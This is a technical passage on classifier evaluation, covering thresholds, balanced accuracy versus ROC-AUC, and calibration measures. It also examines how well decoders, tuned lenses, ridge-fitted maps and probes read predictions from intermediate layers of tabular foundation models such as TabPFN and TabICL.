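This is the form in *When Does Synthetic Data Augmentation Improve Score-Based Imbalanced Classification?* (2026). A case raises the integral if $f_1(x)$ is larger than $f_0(x)$ and lowers it if it is smaller, so the best set contains exactly the cases for which $f_1(x) \geq f_0(x)$. By Bayes' rule, the true probability $\eta$ that a case is positive satisfies

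$$\frac{\eta}{1-\eta} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)}$$

The densities are equal when $\eta = \pi$, and $f_1$ is larger when $\eta > \pi$. Balanced accuracy is therefore highest when the user calls a case positive if its probability $\eta$ is higher than the prevalence $\pi$.

Other researchers arrive at the same threshold by different routes. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026), in *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC*, show that the lowest achievable balanced error, which is 1 minus balanced accuracy, is the average over all cases of

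$$\frac{1}{2}\min\left(\frac{\eta}{\pi},\; \frac{1-\eta}{1-\pi}\right)$$

The first term is the loss from calling a case negative, and the second is the loss from calling it positive. They are equal when $\eta = \pi$.

*Correcting Class Imbalance in Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Tabular Classification* (McDowell, Stromberg and Sankar, 2026) starts from the weight given to each type of error. Balanced accuracy gives each class the same total weight, so at a prevalence of 10% one missed positive counts as much as nine false alarms, and the threshold with the lowest expected loss is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. A user who weights errors differently needs a different threshold, even if it lowers balanced accuracy.

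If only 10% of cases in the normal example are positive, each case still provides the same evidence, but a calibrated model must account for the lower prevalence. By Bayes' rule, it does so by adding $\ln(0.1/0.9) = -2.20$ to every log-odds score. ROC-AUC stays at 0.921.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy | Plain accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.461 | 0.982 | 0.721 | 0.930 |
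| 0.1 | 0.841 | 0.841 | 0.841 | 0.841 |

Among 1,000 cases, 100 of them positive, a threshold of 0.5 gives 46 true positives and 16 false positives. A threshold of 0.1 gives 84 true positives and 143 false positives. The lower threshold results in more than twice as many total errors but gives higher balanced accuracy.

As in the earlier bankruptcy example, the model here is perfectly calibrated but has a low balanced accuracy at the default threshold, 0.721 when a different threshold would give 0.841. If half of the cases in the population were positive and the scores within each class stayed the same, the scores would be miscalibrated by an offset of −2.20, but sensitivity, specificity and balanced accuracy would not change. A low balanced accuracy alone therefore cannot show that a model is miscalibrated.

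McDowell and colleagues tested TabPFN-2.5 on 11 two-class datasets and found that moving the threshold from 0.5 to the share of positives among the labelled rows raised average balanced accuracy from 0.710 to 0.793. They describe the uncorrected model as biased towards the common class when the labelled rows are imbalanced. But their test sets always contained equal numbers of each class, and a model perfectly calibrated for imbalanced rows would also look biased on such a test. Part of what they call bias may be the model correctly using the class proportions of the labelled rows, which differed from those of the test cases.

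### More than two classes

With several classes, a readout produces one output $z_k$ per class $k$ and turns the outputs into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The model predicts the class with the largest output, so there is no single threshold to misplace. The equivalent error is adding a different constant to each class's output. Adding the same constant to every output doesn't change the predictions, but raising one class's output relative to the others makes the model assign it cases that belong to other classes.

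*A simple plug-in bagging ensemble based on threshold-moving* proves that, for any number of classes, choosing the class with the largest ratio of true probability to prevalence maximizes balanced accuracy. This amounts to subtracting the logarithm of each class's prevalence from its output, which is a per-class offset. With two classes, it is the same as setting the threshold at the prevalence.

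ROC-AUC is less well behaved here than with two classes. The multiclass version mentioned earlier, which compares each class with all the others in turn, is called one-versus-rest, and its value is the average over the classes. The log-odds of class $k$ against all the others are

$$\ln\frac{p_k}{1-p_k} = z_k - \ln\sum_{j \neq k} e^{z_j}$$

An offset on class $k$ moves this quantity by the same amount for every case, so the ranking for class $k$ does not change. For any other class, the offset is inside the sum, and its effect depends on the case's $z_k$. A positive offset lowers the quantity more for cases that resemble class $k$, so the ranking for the other class can change.

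Three invented cases show how balanced accuracy can fall while the ranking stays the same. Adding 1.10 to class B's output triples B's weight before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1.

| Case | True class | Probabilities for A, B, C before | Probabilities for A, B, C after |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | B | 0.40, 0.50, 0.10 | 0.20, 0.75, 0.05 |
| Y | C | 0.35, 0.10, 0.55 | 0.29, 0.25, 0.46 |
| Z | A | 0.45, 0.40, 0.15 | 0.25, 0.67, 0.08 |

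Before the change, all three decisions are correct. Afterwards, the most probable class for Z is B, and balanced accuracy drops from 1 to 0.67. The cases keep the same order when ranked by their probability for B or for C. But Z, the only true A, no longer has the highest probability for A and now ranks behind Y, which cuts the ROC-AUC for class A from 1 to 0.5 and the average ROC-AUC over the three classes from 1 to 0.83. In a multiclass task, offsets can cause a small loss of one-versus-rest ROC-AUC, so such a loss does not prove that the layer has lost information.

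Guo and colleagues point out that temperature scaling, which divides all outputs by one positive number called the temperature, never changes the most probable class, so it leaves the decisions unchanged. Two more flexible methods they describe, vector and matrix scaling, also add an offset for each class and can change the decisions.

But with more than two classes, multiplying all logits by the same factor can reorder cases. Suppose one case has probabilities 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, and another has 0.42, 0.29 and 0.29. The first case has the higher probability for the first class. When all logits double, its probability for that class rises to 0.49, while the second case's rises to 0.51 because its other two classes are much less probable than its first.

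*Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) contains a four-class example of the same effect, in which three images are ranked by the probability of their most probable class. Image B ranks second before the temperature is changed, first at a temperature of 0.3, and last at a temperature of 3.

It is less clear how often such swaps happen in practice. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) gives a formula for the temperature at which two cases tie and concludes that temperature scaling can reorder only a vanishingly small subset of inputs. But two cases trade places if they tie at any temperature between the old one and the new one, not just at one exact temperature, so swaps could be more common than the paper concludes.

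### The dispute over ROC-AUC

Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues argue that because ROC-AUC ignores thresholds, it does real harm when governments use it to choose and defend risk assessment tools. One of their cases is PATTERN, which the US Department of Justice uses to estimate whether people leaving federal prison will be rearrested or returned to custody. Its developers judged it mainly by ROC-AUC. But decisions about prisoners depend on the thresholds that divide them into four risk levels, and the department has changed those thresholds several times. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues regard the choice of thresholds as a policy decision that is not visible in a single figure for the whole curve.

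They also give examples in which the classifier with the higher ROC-AUC has the lower accuracy. In one, a classifier with a ROC-AUC of 0.84 classifies 60% of ten cases correctly at a threshold of 0.5, while the classifier described above, with a ROC-AUC of 0.64, classifies 80% correctly. Much of that difference comes from the threshold, since lowering the first classifier's threshold past two more cases raises its accuracy to 80% too. In their other pair, each classifier uses its best threshold, and the one with the lower ROC-AUC is still more accurate, at 90% compared with 80%. The two ROC curves have different shapes, and no change of threshold would reverse the result.

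Baker and colleagues replied in 2024 that most of these complaints apply to any metric used alone. Accuracy, which the critics use for comparison, is a poor standard because it depends heavily on prevalence and weights false positives and false negatives equally. It doesn't measure calibration either. They defend ROC-AUC because it summarizes performance across thresholds and can be compared between datasets with different prevalence. It is also useful when a developer expects to set thresholds later, for example separate ones for different groups. When only some thresholds matter, they suggest using the area under that part of the curve. Overall, they recommend using several metrics together.

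Baker and colleagues count independence from prevalence as a strength, but it looks like a weakness to someone who has to act on a flag. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), which is about predicting rare violence, describes a tool with a ROC-AUC of 0.70. About 70% of its high-risk flags are correct when half of the people assessed go on to be violent, and about 10% are correct when 3% do.

An older form of the dispute is about comparing models. The statistician David Hand objected in 2009 that when ROC-AUC is read as an average over the possible costs of errors, it weights those costs differently for each model. Peter Flach and colleagues answered in 2011 that the objection disappears if the threshold is instead the score of a randomly chosen case. In Baranovski's account, both are right under their own readings of ROC-AUC.

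Baranovski recommends judging a model by its gap $J$ at the threshold or policy that people will use, if they know it in advance. In one of the paper's examples, a lender who can fund only three of ten applicants compares two models, with ROC-AUCs of 0.80 and 0.72. Two of the first model's top three applicants will repay, and all three of the second model's will. Balanced accuracy at that cutoff is 0.6 for the first model and 0.8 for the second. The first model's higher ROC-AUC comes from its ranking of applicants further down the list, whom the lender will turn away under either model.

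## Why does the final decoder misread earlier layers, and does a new one help?

A model's original decoder learns only from the last layer's activations. If it is applied after layer 6 of 12, its input has the right length, but the numbers may represent something different. Balef and colleagues conclude that early layers of tabular models already contain enough information for a reliable prediction, though it is "not necessarily aligned with the original decoder". On this account, layers at different depths represent class information in different coordinates, so the original decoder's early scores have the wrong offset, scale or both. If so, a new decoder trained for that layer should correct them.

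### How skipped layers turn into an offset

Because each layer adds to a running total, the activations after the last layer, $h_L$, are the activations after layer $\ell$ plus everything the later layers add, which we can call $r$:

$$h_L = h_\ell + r$$

Suppose the decoder is linear, so that the log-odds are a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, $z = w \cdot h + c$. Applying it after layer $\ell$ gives a score $z_\ell$, which differs from the final score $z_L$ by the skipped layers' contribution:

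$$z_L = z_\ell + w \cdot r$$

If $w \cdot r$ is the same for every case, the early score is off by a constant. If $w \cdot r$ also contains a part proportional to $z_\ell$, the scale is wrong too. Neither error changes the order of the cases, as long as the scale factor stays positive. Any other variation in $w \cdot r$ between cases can change the order.

The later layers could plausibly add a constant because training corrects only the final sum. If they add 3 to every case's log-odds, the final prediction is right and training doesn't push the earlier layers to supply those 3 units. In the example with normally distributed scores, stopping early would omit them, and balanced accuracy would fall from 0.841 to 0.651 while ROC-AUC stayed at 0.921.

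| Earlier activations compared with the final ones | Effect on the original decoder's scores | Ranking | Decisions at log-odds of 0 | Smallest repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted by the same vector in every case | Offset | Unchanged | Worse | Add a constant |
| Same class difference, but smaller | Smaller scale | Unchanged | Unchanged without an offset | Multiply by a constant |
| Class difference in another direction | Scores say little about the class | Near chance | Near chance | A matrix or a new decoder |
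| No class difference yet | Scores say little about the class | Near chance | Near chance | None |

The original decoder does equally badly on an earlier layer whether that layer represents the class difference in a different direction from the one the decoder reads or doesn't represent it yet. Distinguishing these two cases requires a new readout.

Real tabular models are more complicated. The TabPFN decoders have two linear layers with a nonlinear step between them, so a constant shift in the activations can move some scores more than others and reorder the cases. Four of the six models that Balef and colleagues studied also rescale the running total after each addition, so the sum above is only an approximation.

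### From the logit lens to the tuned lens

The logit lens comes from language models, where the decoder is a matrix $W_U$ with one output for each token (a word or piece of a word). Setting all later contributions to zero gives its formula:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \text{LayerNorm}[h_\ell]\,W_U$$

In 2020, nostalgebraist applied GPT-2's final LayerNorm and decoder to the output of its earlier layers. LayerNorm is the rescaling step that the model applies before its decoder. The predictions moved fairly steadily towards the final answer from layer to layer. A year later the same method failed on the GPT-Neo models, and running the model's last layer before decoding helped only in part.

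*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports that in BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, the logit lens's top prediction at more than half the layers was often the token the model had just received. Even where the logit lens gave sensible predictions, it consistently gave some tokens too much probability and others too little.

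To measure this bias, they averaged each token's probability over many positions in a text, once for the full model, $p(v)$, and once for the lens at layer $\ell$, $q_\ell(v)$. They then compared the two averages using KL divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q_\ell) = \sum_v p(v)\,\log_2 \frac{p(v)}{q_\ell(v)}$$

The bias was about 4 to 5 bits at most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, which means the lens probability of a token drawn from the full model's average distribution was typically 16 to 32 times too low. By the same measure, Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differed by only 0.0068 bits, despite their very different sizes.

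This bias is the many-class version of an offset. In a two-class task, the equivalent check would compare the average probability of the positive class at an early layer with its average at the last layer. Bias is measured against the full model's output, not the true labels, so a lens can have no bias and still be miscalibrated if the full model is miscalibrated.

Belrose and colleagues repaired the lens in two steps. They first replaced the missing contributions with a learned constant vector $b_\ell$ instead of zero. They then added a learned matrix $A_\ell$, because the activations differed between layers by more than a constant. A few coordinates had very large variance in some layers and not in others, and the pattern of correlations between coordinates drifted with depth, often with a sharp change at the last layer. The result is the tuned lens:

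$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

They trained each layer's $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to minimise the KL divergence between the full model's prediction and the lens's, with the model itself frozen. Training began with $A_\ell$ as the identity matrix, which leaves the activations as they are, and took 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. The tuned lens had much lower bias than the logit lens, and it predicted the next token better in all the models they tested.

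An affine map (a matrix plus a constant vector) can only recombine numbers that are already in the layer, so its success is good evidence that earlier layers contain much of the prediction in a form that $W_U$ does not fit. Belrose and colleagues also checked that the lens was not relying on information that the model does not use. They removed the directions in the activations that most affected the lens, and found that this tended to have a disproportionate effect on the model's own output too.

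### Training a decoder for each layer

Later work on tabular models used the same idea but replaced the whole decoder. Belrose and colleagues had advised against this for language models, where a new $W_U$ took longer to train and often ended up worse. But $W_U$ has between 50,000 and 250,000 outputs, while a TabPFN model's decoder has ten, one for each possible class.

In *Early Stopping Tabular In-Context Learning*, Küken, Purucker and Hutter (2025) trained a new decoder for every layer of TabPFN(v2) except the last, which kept the original decoder. They used the original decoder's design, froze the rest of the model, and trained each new decoder on about 820,000 synthetic tables. On the 34 small datasets of PMLBmini, the new decoders matched the full model's ROC-AUC from as early as layer 5 and clearly beat the original decoder at intermediate layers. They call this accuracy, but they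 plot ROC-AUC, so the result concerns ranking. The evidence that layer-specific decoders also make better decisions comes from Balef and colleagues' balanced-accuracy curves.

Balef and colleagues trained the decoders for all six of their models in almost the same way. They used 819,200 synthetic tables per decoder (200 rounds of 512 steps, with eight tables per step). These tables had 2 to 30 columns, up to ten classes and at most 1,024 rows. Some test tables had 10,000 rows or 95 columns, so good results on those tables mean the decoders worked well outside their training range.

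These decoders learned from the synthetic tables' labels, whereas the tuned lens learned to match the full model's predictions. A decoder trained on labels may use information that the later layers ignore, and its probabilities will be fitted to the tables it saw in training. Its success at layer 5 therefore shows that layer 5 contains the class information, but is weaker evidence about why the original decoder fails.

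How much a new decoder helps depends on the model. Of the three models in the 2025 study by Balef and colleagues, only TabPFN(v2) needed one, and their 2026 similarity measurements may explain why. In TabPFN(v2), TabPFN(2.5) and the LimiX models, activations are similar within blocks of neighbouring layers and change more sharply between blocks, but TabPFN(v1) and TabICL show no such blocks. A decoder trained on the last layer may suit earlier layers better when activations change gradually, although nobody has tested this directly.

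### A linear map fitted without labels

Cannistraci and Vogt kept the original decoder and changed the activations instead, as Belrose and colleagues had done. To replace the layers between depth $s$ and depth $e$, they ran the full model once on the user's table and recorded the activations at both depths, $H_s$ and $H_e$, with one row for each row of the table. They then fitted a matrix $W$ and a vector $b$ by ridge regression:

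$$(W^*, b^*) = \arg\min_{W,\,b}\; \lVert H_e - (H_s W + b)\rVert_F^2 + \lambda \lVert W\rVert_F^2$$

The first term is the squared error in predicting the later activations from the earlier ones, and the second penalises large weights. The exact solution takes a fraction of a second to compute. They used at most 500 rows and chose the penalty strength, $\lambda$, by measuring the error on a quarter of them. The fit needs no labels beyond those already in the model's input.

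They also chose which $k$ layers to replace without labels. For each candidate window they compared the full model's probabilities with the compressed model's on a separate set of unlabelled rows, and picked the window with the smallest average divergence:

$$(s^*, e^*) = \arg\min_{(s,e):\,e-s=k}\; \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\text{KL}\big(p_{\text{full}}(y\mid x)\,\|\,p_{(s,e)}(y\mid x)\big)\right]$$

An error of a given size in the activations can change the predictions a lot or very little, depending on what the remaining layers and the decoder do with it. Measuring the divergence between probabilities accounts for this and also penalises offsets, which ROC-AUC would miss. But the divergence is only used to select the window. The map is fitted to minimise error in the activations, so the final scores can still be offset.

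Deleting the layers without adding the map caused a far larger loss. The table shows average ROC-AUC on the eight clinical datasets.

| Model | Full model | One layer kept, with the map | One layer kept, without the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 0.904 | 0.862 | 0.481 |
| TabDPT | 0.902 | 0.898 | 0.485 |
| LimiX-16M | 0.904 | 0.888 | 0.565 |
| Orion-MSP | 0.883 | 0.870 | 0.755 |
| Orion-Bix | 0.886 | 0.891 | 0.775 |
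| TabFM | 0.914 | 0.908 | 0.799 |
| TabICL | 0.912 | 0.909 | 0.839 |
| TabPFN-3 | 0.908 | 0.906 | 0.880 |

Without the map, three of the eight models collapse to chance in Cannistraci and Vogt's figures, although they write that most do. The other five kept a ROC-AUC of roughly 0.69 to 0.88 on both the benchmark suites and the clinical data, so their original decoders could rank cases to some extent without correction.

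TabDPT gives the clearest comparison. It always kept its first layer, so the version without the map amounts to a logit lens after layer 1, and the version with the map amounts to a tuned lens there. TabDPT's decoder begins with a linear layer, so Cannistraci and Vogt could also merge the map into that layer, which changed the predictions by at most a few millionths. For this model, adding the map is equivalent to changing the decoder's weights.

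#### Is the map better than a probe?

Cannistraci and Vogt also trained a logistic regression on labelled activations from just before each window and discarded the rest of the model. The label-free map matched or beat this probe in 81% of 2,664 combinations of model, dataset, random split and window size. The probe's median loss of ROC-AUC relative to the full model was about 0.02 at every depth. The map's median loss was 0.003 for windows that began in the first third of the layers and zero for those that began in the last third. TabPFNv2 was an exception at early layers, where the map lost more than the probe (0.082 versus 0.048).

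They conclude that converting activations into the form that the existing decoder handles is better than training a new decoder. But the comparison favours the map in two ways. Unless the window reaches the last layer, the map's version of the model still runs the layers after the window, while the probe stops before the window. Some of the map's advantage may therefore come from the extra computation. The probe also learned from the labels of rows that the model receives as labelled input. If its training activations came from those rows, it could have learned partly to recover a label that the activations already contained, a problem Balef and colleagues took care to avoid with their own probes.

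#### Is the mismatch the same for every table?

If earlier layers differed from the final one only by a fixed change of coordinates, one map per layer would work on any table. Cannistraci and Vogt tested this by fitting the map on one dataset and applying it to another. At half depth, a TabICL map fitted on one intensive-care database worked almost as well on a second database with the same columns. Between datasets with different columns, transferred maps for TabICL and TabPFN-3 kept 60–65% of the benefit of a map fitted on the target dataset, while those for TabFM kept none.

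With only one layer left, maps transferred poorly. A TabDPT map fitted on another dataset in the same field lost a median of 0.260 in ROC-AUC, compared with 0.012 for a map fitted on the target dataset and 0.433 with no map. In a small model trained for the study, maps fitted on 20 synthetic tasks gave an average ROC-AUC of 0.43 to 0.83, depending on depth.

So the map does more than correct a fixed mismatch. It learns to reproduce the full model's later activations on one table, and those activations contain the full model's predictions. It can therefore learn which early features go with which predicted class in that table, much like a probe trained with those predictions as labels. The decoders of Küken and colleagues and of Balef and colleagues are better evidence for a fixed mismatch, since each works across many tables without refitting.

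### Probing TabPFNv2 block by block

Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026) seem at first to contradict the finding that class information is available by layer 5. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, they trained a logistic-regression probe on 49 datasets after each of TabPFNv2's blocks (layers), which they numbered from 0 to 11.

| Readout | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always the most common class | about 0.50 |
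| Probe after block 7 | 0.470 |
| Probe after block 8 | 0.467 |
| Probe after block 9 | 0.780 |
| Probe after block 10 | 0.798 |
| Probe after block 11 (the last) | 0.602 |
| Full model with its original decoder | 0.854 |

They interpret the jump at block 9 as the point where the classes become readable. At that block, each unlabelled row's attention (the weights that determine how much it draws on each of the other rows) concentrates on a few labelled rows. A vote among the labelled rows, weighted by this attention, gives probabilities that correlate at 0.89 with the model's own. When they forced the attention at block 9 to be uniform, accuracy fell from 0.874 to 0.488, about the accuracy of always choosing the most common class.

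A probe can score poorly even when the activations contain the class information. At the last block, the probe drops to 0.602, while the original decoder gets 0.854 from the same activations. A small nonlinear network did little better than a linear readout on these activations and remained about 25 percentage points below the full model. On TabICLv2, by contrast, a new linear readout of the last layer reached 0.859, compared with the model's own 0.864.

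The probe's low accuracy in the middle of TabPFNv2 may come from how Biloš and colleagues trained it. According to their main text, they fitted it on labelled rows and tested it on unlabelled ones. If so, the probe may have learned to recover each row's own label from coordinates that hold nothing comparable in an unlabelled row. This would explain why it does worse than always choosing the most common class at every block before block 9 except block 4, where it reaches 0.522. An appendix instead describes a split within the labelled rows, but then the held-out rows would contain their labels too, and accuracies this low would be surprising.

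Küken and colleagues trained their decoders to predict unlabelled rows across hundreds of thousands of tables, so these decoders are better evidence of what layer 5 contains. Balef and colleagues also found that the distance between the classes in TabPFN(v2)'s activations increases sharply at layer 5. Together with the probing results, these findings suggest that a new readout helps TabPFNv2 if it is trained on many tables, but may make predictions worse if it is fitted to the labelled rows of only one.

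#### Frozen and retrained probes

Another experiment by Biloš and colleagues separates misplaced information from lost information more directly. They trained a probe on an intact model, disabled one part of the model, and tested the same probe again. Then they trained a new probe on the damaged model's activations. Any accuracy the new probe recovers was lost only because the coordinates had changed. If some accuracy can't be recovered, the information behind it may be gone, or it may survive in a form that a linear probe can't use.

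Disabling the component of TabICLv2 that compresses each row's columns into a single list of activations cut the old probe's accuracy from 0.812 to 0.555. A new probe reached 0.752, recovering about three quarters of the loss. In TabPFNv2, disabling part of block 9 cut the old probe's accuracy from 0.780 to 0.451 across 49 datasets, but on a subset of 11, a retrained probe lost only 6 points.

Biloš and colleagues also interpret block 0 of TabPFNv2 as setting up coordinates for all the later blocks. Their evidence is weaker, because even a retrained probe lost 48 points on the 11 datasets after they disabled part of the block. These experiments damage a model instead of stopping it early, but they show that a readout can fail badly on activations that still contain most of the class information.

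### Other explanations for the gap

Missing information explains some failures in the earliest layers. When Cannistraci and Vogt kept only the first layer of TabPFNv2 and mapped its activations to the decoder, ROC-AUC fell by 0.281, compared with 0.071 when they kept only the last layer. Balef and colleagues found that probes transferred better from earlier layers to later ones than from later to earlier, which suggests that later layers preserve earlier features and add new ones.

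Misreading by the final decoder is a poor explanation for why later intermediate layers rank cases well but classify them badly. At those layers, the final decoder's scores rank cases as well as a layer-specific decoder's do, so most of the information needed for ranking reaches the final decoder's output. Two decoders with equal ROC-AUCs can still differ near the decision threshold, and comparing their full ROC curves would show any such difference.

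The tables used to train the new decoders are another possible cause. Among the six models, only TabPFN(v1) and TabICL have a public generator for their training data, so both groups had to use substitutes for TabPFN(v2). Küken and colleagues used a generator that Müller and colleagues published in 2023, and Balef and colleagues used TabICL's. Both groups found good ranking at early layers, so this result probably doesn't depend on one kind of table.

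The last layer is a useful control for comparing decisions. The original decoder was trained to read that layer, so any advantage a new decoder has there must come from the new decoder's training. In Balef and colleagues' curves, the original decoder catches up in the late layers, which suggests that the training tables alone don't explain the gap between the decoders. TabICL is a clearer case because its new decoders were trained on tables from its own generator, so a change of tables could not cause a gap in that model. Balef and colleagues worry about the opposite effect, that TabICL's tables may be a poor match for some models and make their new decoders worse.

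Class imbalance is harder to rule out because it can produce the same pattern without a stray offset. Suppose that 10% of cases are positive, and that a middle layer's score includes the full effect of this low prevalence (−2.20 in log-odds) but only half of the evidence about each case. In the normal example, sensitivity at the default threshold falls from 0.461 with all the evidence to 0.116, and balanced accuracy falls from 0.721 to 0.557, while ROC-AUC stays at 0.921. The later layers would then strengthen the evidence, and the original decoder could be well aligned with the middle layer.

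The two causes should produce different errors. An offset from misalignment can push cases towards either class, and should lower balanced accuracy even when the classes are equally common. Weak evidence combined with low prevalence should push cases towards the more common class, an effect that should disappear when the classes are equally common. Sorting the datasets by prevalence and reporting sensitivity and specificity separately would distinguish the two causes, but Balef and colleagues report balanced accuracy averaged over each benchmark, which mixes rare-event tasks such as bankruptcy prediction with the others.

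## What does prediction entropy say about miscalibration?

Besides the original decoder's low balanced accuracy, Balef and colleagues cite its prediction entropy (how evenly a prediction spreads its probability over the classes) as a sign of poor calibration. For class probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_K$,

$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \ln p_k$$

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. A two-class prediction has its highest entropy, 0.693, at a probability of 0.5. The entropy falls to 0.611 at 0.7, 0.500 at 0.8, 0.325 at 0.9 and 0.056 at 0.99. Probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 have the same entropy because the formula treats both classes alike. The calculation uses no labels, so entropy alone does not show whether the probabilities match the actual outcomes.

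### Entropy after each layer

Balef and colleagues plotted the average entropy of the predictions after every layer. Entropy fell steeply in the early layers, which they interpret as the model forming a confident prediction early. The curves were irregular with the original decoder, which they take as one sign that this decoder is unreliable at intermediate layers. Late in the network, entropy kept falling, or at least changing, after performance had settled. They use this as part of their evidence for a final calibration stage, and describe the need for calibration as "consistent with" the entropy curves.

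They also skipped, repeated and swapped layers, and measured the entropy of the resulting predictions. In TabPFN(2.5), the prediction's certainty came mainly from the final layers. The effect was weaker in the other five models.

The argument is right that if a readout's entropy changes while its ROC-AUC stays the same, its scores must be changing in a way that roughly preserves their order. But many such changes are possible, and some leave every decision the same. Finding out whether the probabilities are improving requires comparing them with outcomes, as log loss does.

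### Why log loss equals entropy in a calibrated model

Take all the cases to which a two-class model gives a probability $p$. If the model is calibrated, a share $p$ of them are positive, and each of those costs $-\ln p$ in log loss. The rest cost $-\ln(1-p)$ each. The average log loss of the group is therefore

$$-p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

which is the entropy of the prediction. This holds at every value of $p$, so a calibrated model's expected log loss equals its expected entropy. The argument works in the same way for any number of classes.

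When the model is not calibrated, the two can differ. Let $y$ be 1 for a positive case and 0 for a negative one. Subtracting one formula from the other and simplifying gives

$$\text{log loss} - \text{entropy} = \text{average of } (p - y)\,z$$

where $z$ is the score on the log-odds scale. A positive difference means that the model is overconfident on average, since outcomes agree with its predictions less often than its probabilities imply. A negative difference means that it is underconfident.

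Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, apply this comparison to models that generate text. They call a model entropy calibrated if the entropy of its own generated text equals its log loss on human text. In most of the base models they tested, entropy per token was higher than log loss and rose as the generated text grew longer. They attribute the rise to errors that accumulate as a model continues from its own output, which does not happen in a classifier that makes a single prediction.

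Cao and colleagues also point out that matching average entropy to average log loss is a weaker condition than calibration, because errors can cancel. Suppose a model gives half of its cases a probability of 0.8, and 70% of them are positive. It gives the other half 0.2, and 10% of them are positive. Every prediction has an entropy of 0.500. The log loss is 0.639 in the first half and 0.362 in the second, which also averages 0.500. Yet the average predicted probability is 0.5, while only 40% of cases are positive. The top-label version of expected calibration error (ECE) is also 0, because the model's confidence is always 80% and it is right 80% of the time. The version based on the positive class is 0.1.

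In another example, the ten cases A to J from the first section, the average entropy is 0.513 and the log loss is 0.478, which suggests slight underconfidence. The difference is small even though the classifier misses three of the four positives.

The difference between average log loss and average entropy can miss an offset in the scores because it tests only whether rescaling them would help. If every score is multiplied by a factor $\beta$, the rate at which log loss changes with $\beta$, measured at $\beta = 1$, is the average of $(p-y)\,z$, which equals this difference. Temperature scaling picks the scale with the lowest log loss, so afterwards the difference is always zero, however large an offset remains.

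### Entropy in the example with normal scores

The example with normally distributed scores (means of +2 and −2, standard deviation 2) separates these effects. In every row below, the ROC-AUC is 0.921 and the best threshold would give a balanced accuracy of 0.841.

| Scores | Share positive | Entropy | Log loss | Balanced accuracy at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (calibrated) | 50% | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.841 |
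| Divided by 4 | 50% | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.841 |
| Doubled | 50% | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.841 |
| Lowered by 3 | 50% | 0.27 | 0.84 | 0.651 |
| Lowered by 3, then divided by 3.4 | 50% | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.651 |
| Lowered by 2.20 (calibrated) | 10% | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.721 |
| Original | 10% | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.841 |

Dividing the scores by 4 nearly doubles the entropy but changes no decisions, so balanced accuracy stays the same. Subtracting 3 from them reduces the entropy, because most cases now have a probability close to 0, but balanced accuracy collapses.

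Log loss separates those two rows, since it is below entropy in one and far above it in the other. But it is also above entropy when the scores are doubled, even though the decisions are then fine. In the fifth row, the scale is the best possible for scores with that offset, so log loss and entropy agree while most positives are still missed. Log loss and entropy also agree in the last row, where the predicted risks are too high but happen to give the best decisions for balanced accuracy.

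If an offset were the only thing wrong with an intermediate layer, removing it would raise entropy, in these rows from 0.27 to 0.36. Balef and colleagues mostly saw entropy fall in the late layers. This fits a layer whose scores are too small, but also one whose scores are both too small and offset, as in the fifth row. Only the second would produce a jump in balanced accuracy. The entropy curves therefore support the idea that the last layers change the scale of the scores, but scale alone doesn't explain the jump, and entropy cannot identify what else changed. Log loss at each layer would have helped, but Balef and colleagues did not report it.

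A model's last layer is not a perfect reference either. Ebrahim (2026), in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, simulated patients whose true risks were known and tested three current tabular models on them. One of them, TabICLv2, divides its log-odds by a temperature that its developers fixed in advance at 0.9. This makes every prediction more extreme, which lowers entropy without adding any information about the patients. With 3,000 patients as labelled examples and a true event rate of 3%, the model's average predicted risk was only about 2.4%.

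### The calibration intercept and slope

Offset and scale can be measured directly by fitting a logistic regression of the outcomes on the scores. *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization*, a 2026 paper on clinical data, writes it as

$$\ln\frac{P(y=1)}{1-P(y=1)} = \alpha + \beta z$$

Ideally, the calibration intercept $\alpha$ is 0 and the calibration slope $\beta$ is 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means they are not extreme enough. In the example with equal classes, the scores lowered by 3 have an intercept of 3 and a slope of 1, and the scores divided by 4 have an intercept of 0 and a slope of 4. The row in which log loss and entropy agreed by accident has an intercept of 3 and a slope of 3.4, so the fit detects both errors.

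Ebrahim found slopes both above and below 1 in real models. With 200 labelled patients and an event rate of 10%, the median slope of TabPFN-3.5 was between 1.02 and 1.19, depending on how the outcome related to the patients' features. For TabICLv2 it was between 0.83 and 0.85, and for a penalised logistic regression between 0.72 and 0.75.

The intercept is the true log-odds of a case that scores exactly 0, which is where the default threshold lies. If the logistic fit is good, the true probability there equals the prevalence, which makes the default threshold the best one for balanced accuracy, exactly when

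$$\alpha = b, \qquad b = \ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

where $\pi$ is the prevalence. The slope makes no difference as long as it is positive. With equal classes $b$ is 0, so an intercept of 3 is harmful. At a prevalence of 10%, $b$ is −2.20. The calibrated scores have an intercept of 0 and do badly at the default threshold, while the uncalibrated scores in the last row have an intercept of −2.20 and do as well as possible.

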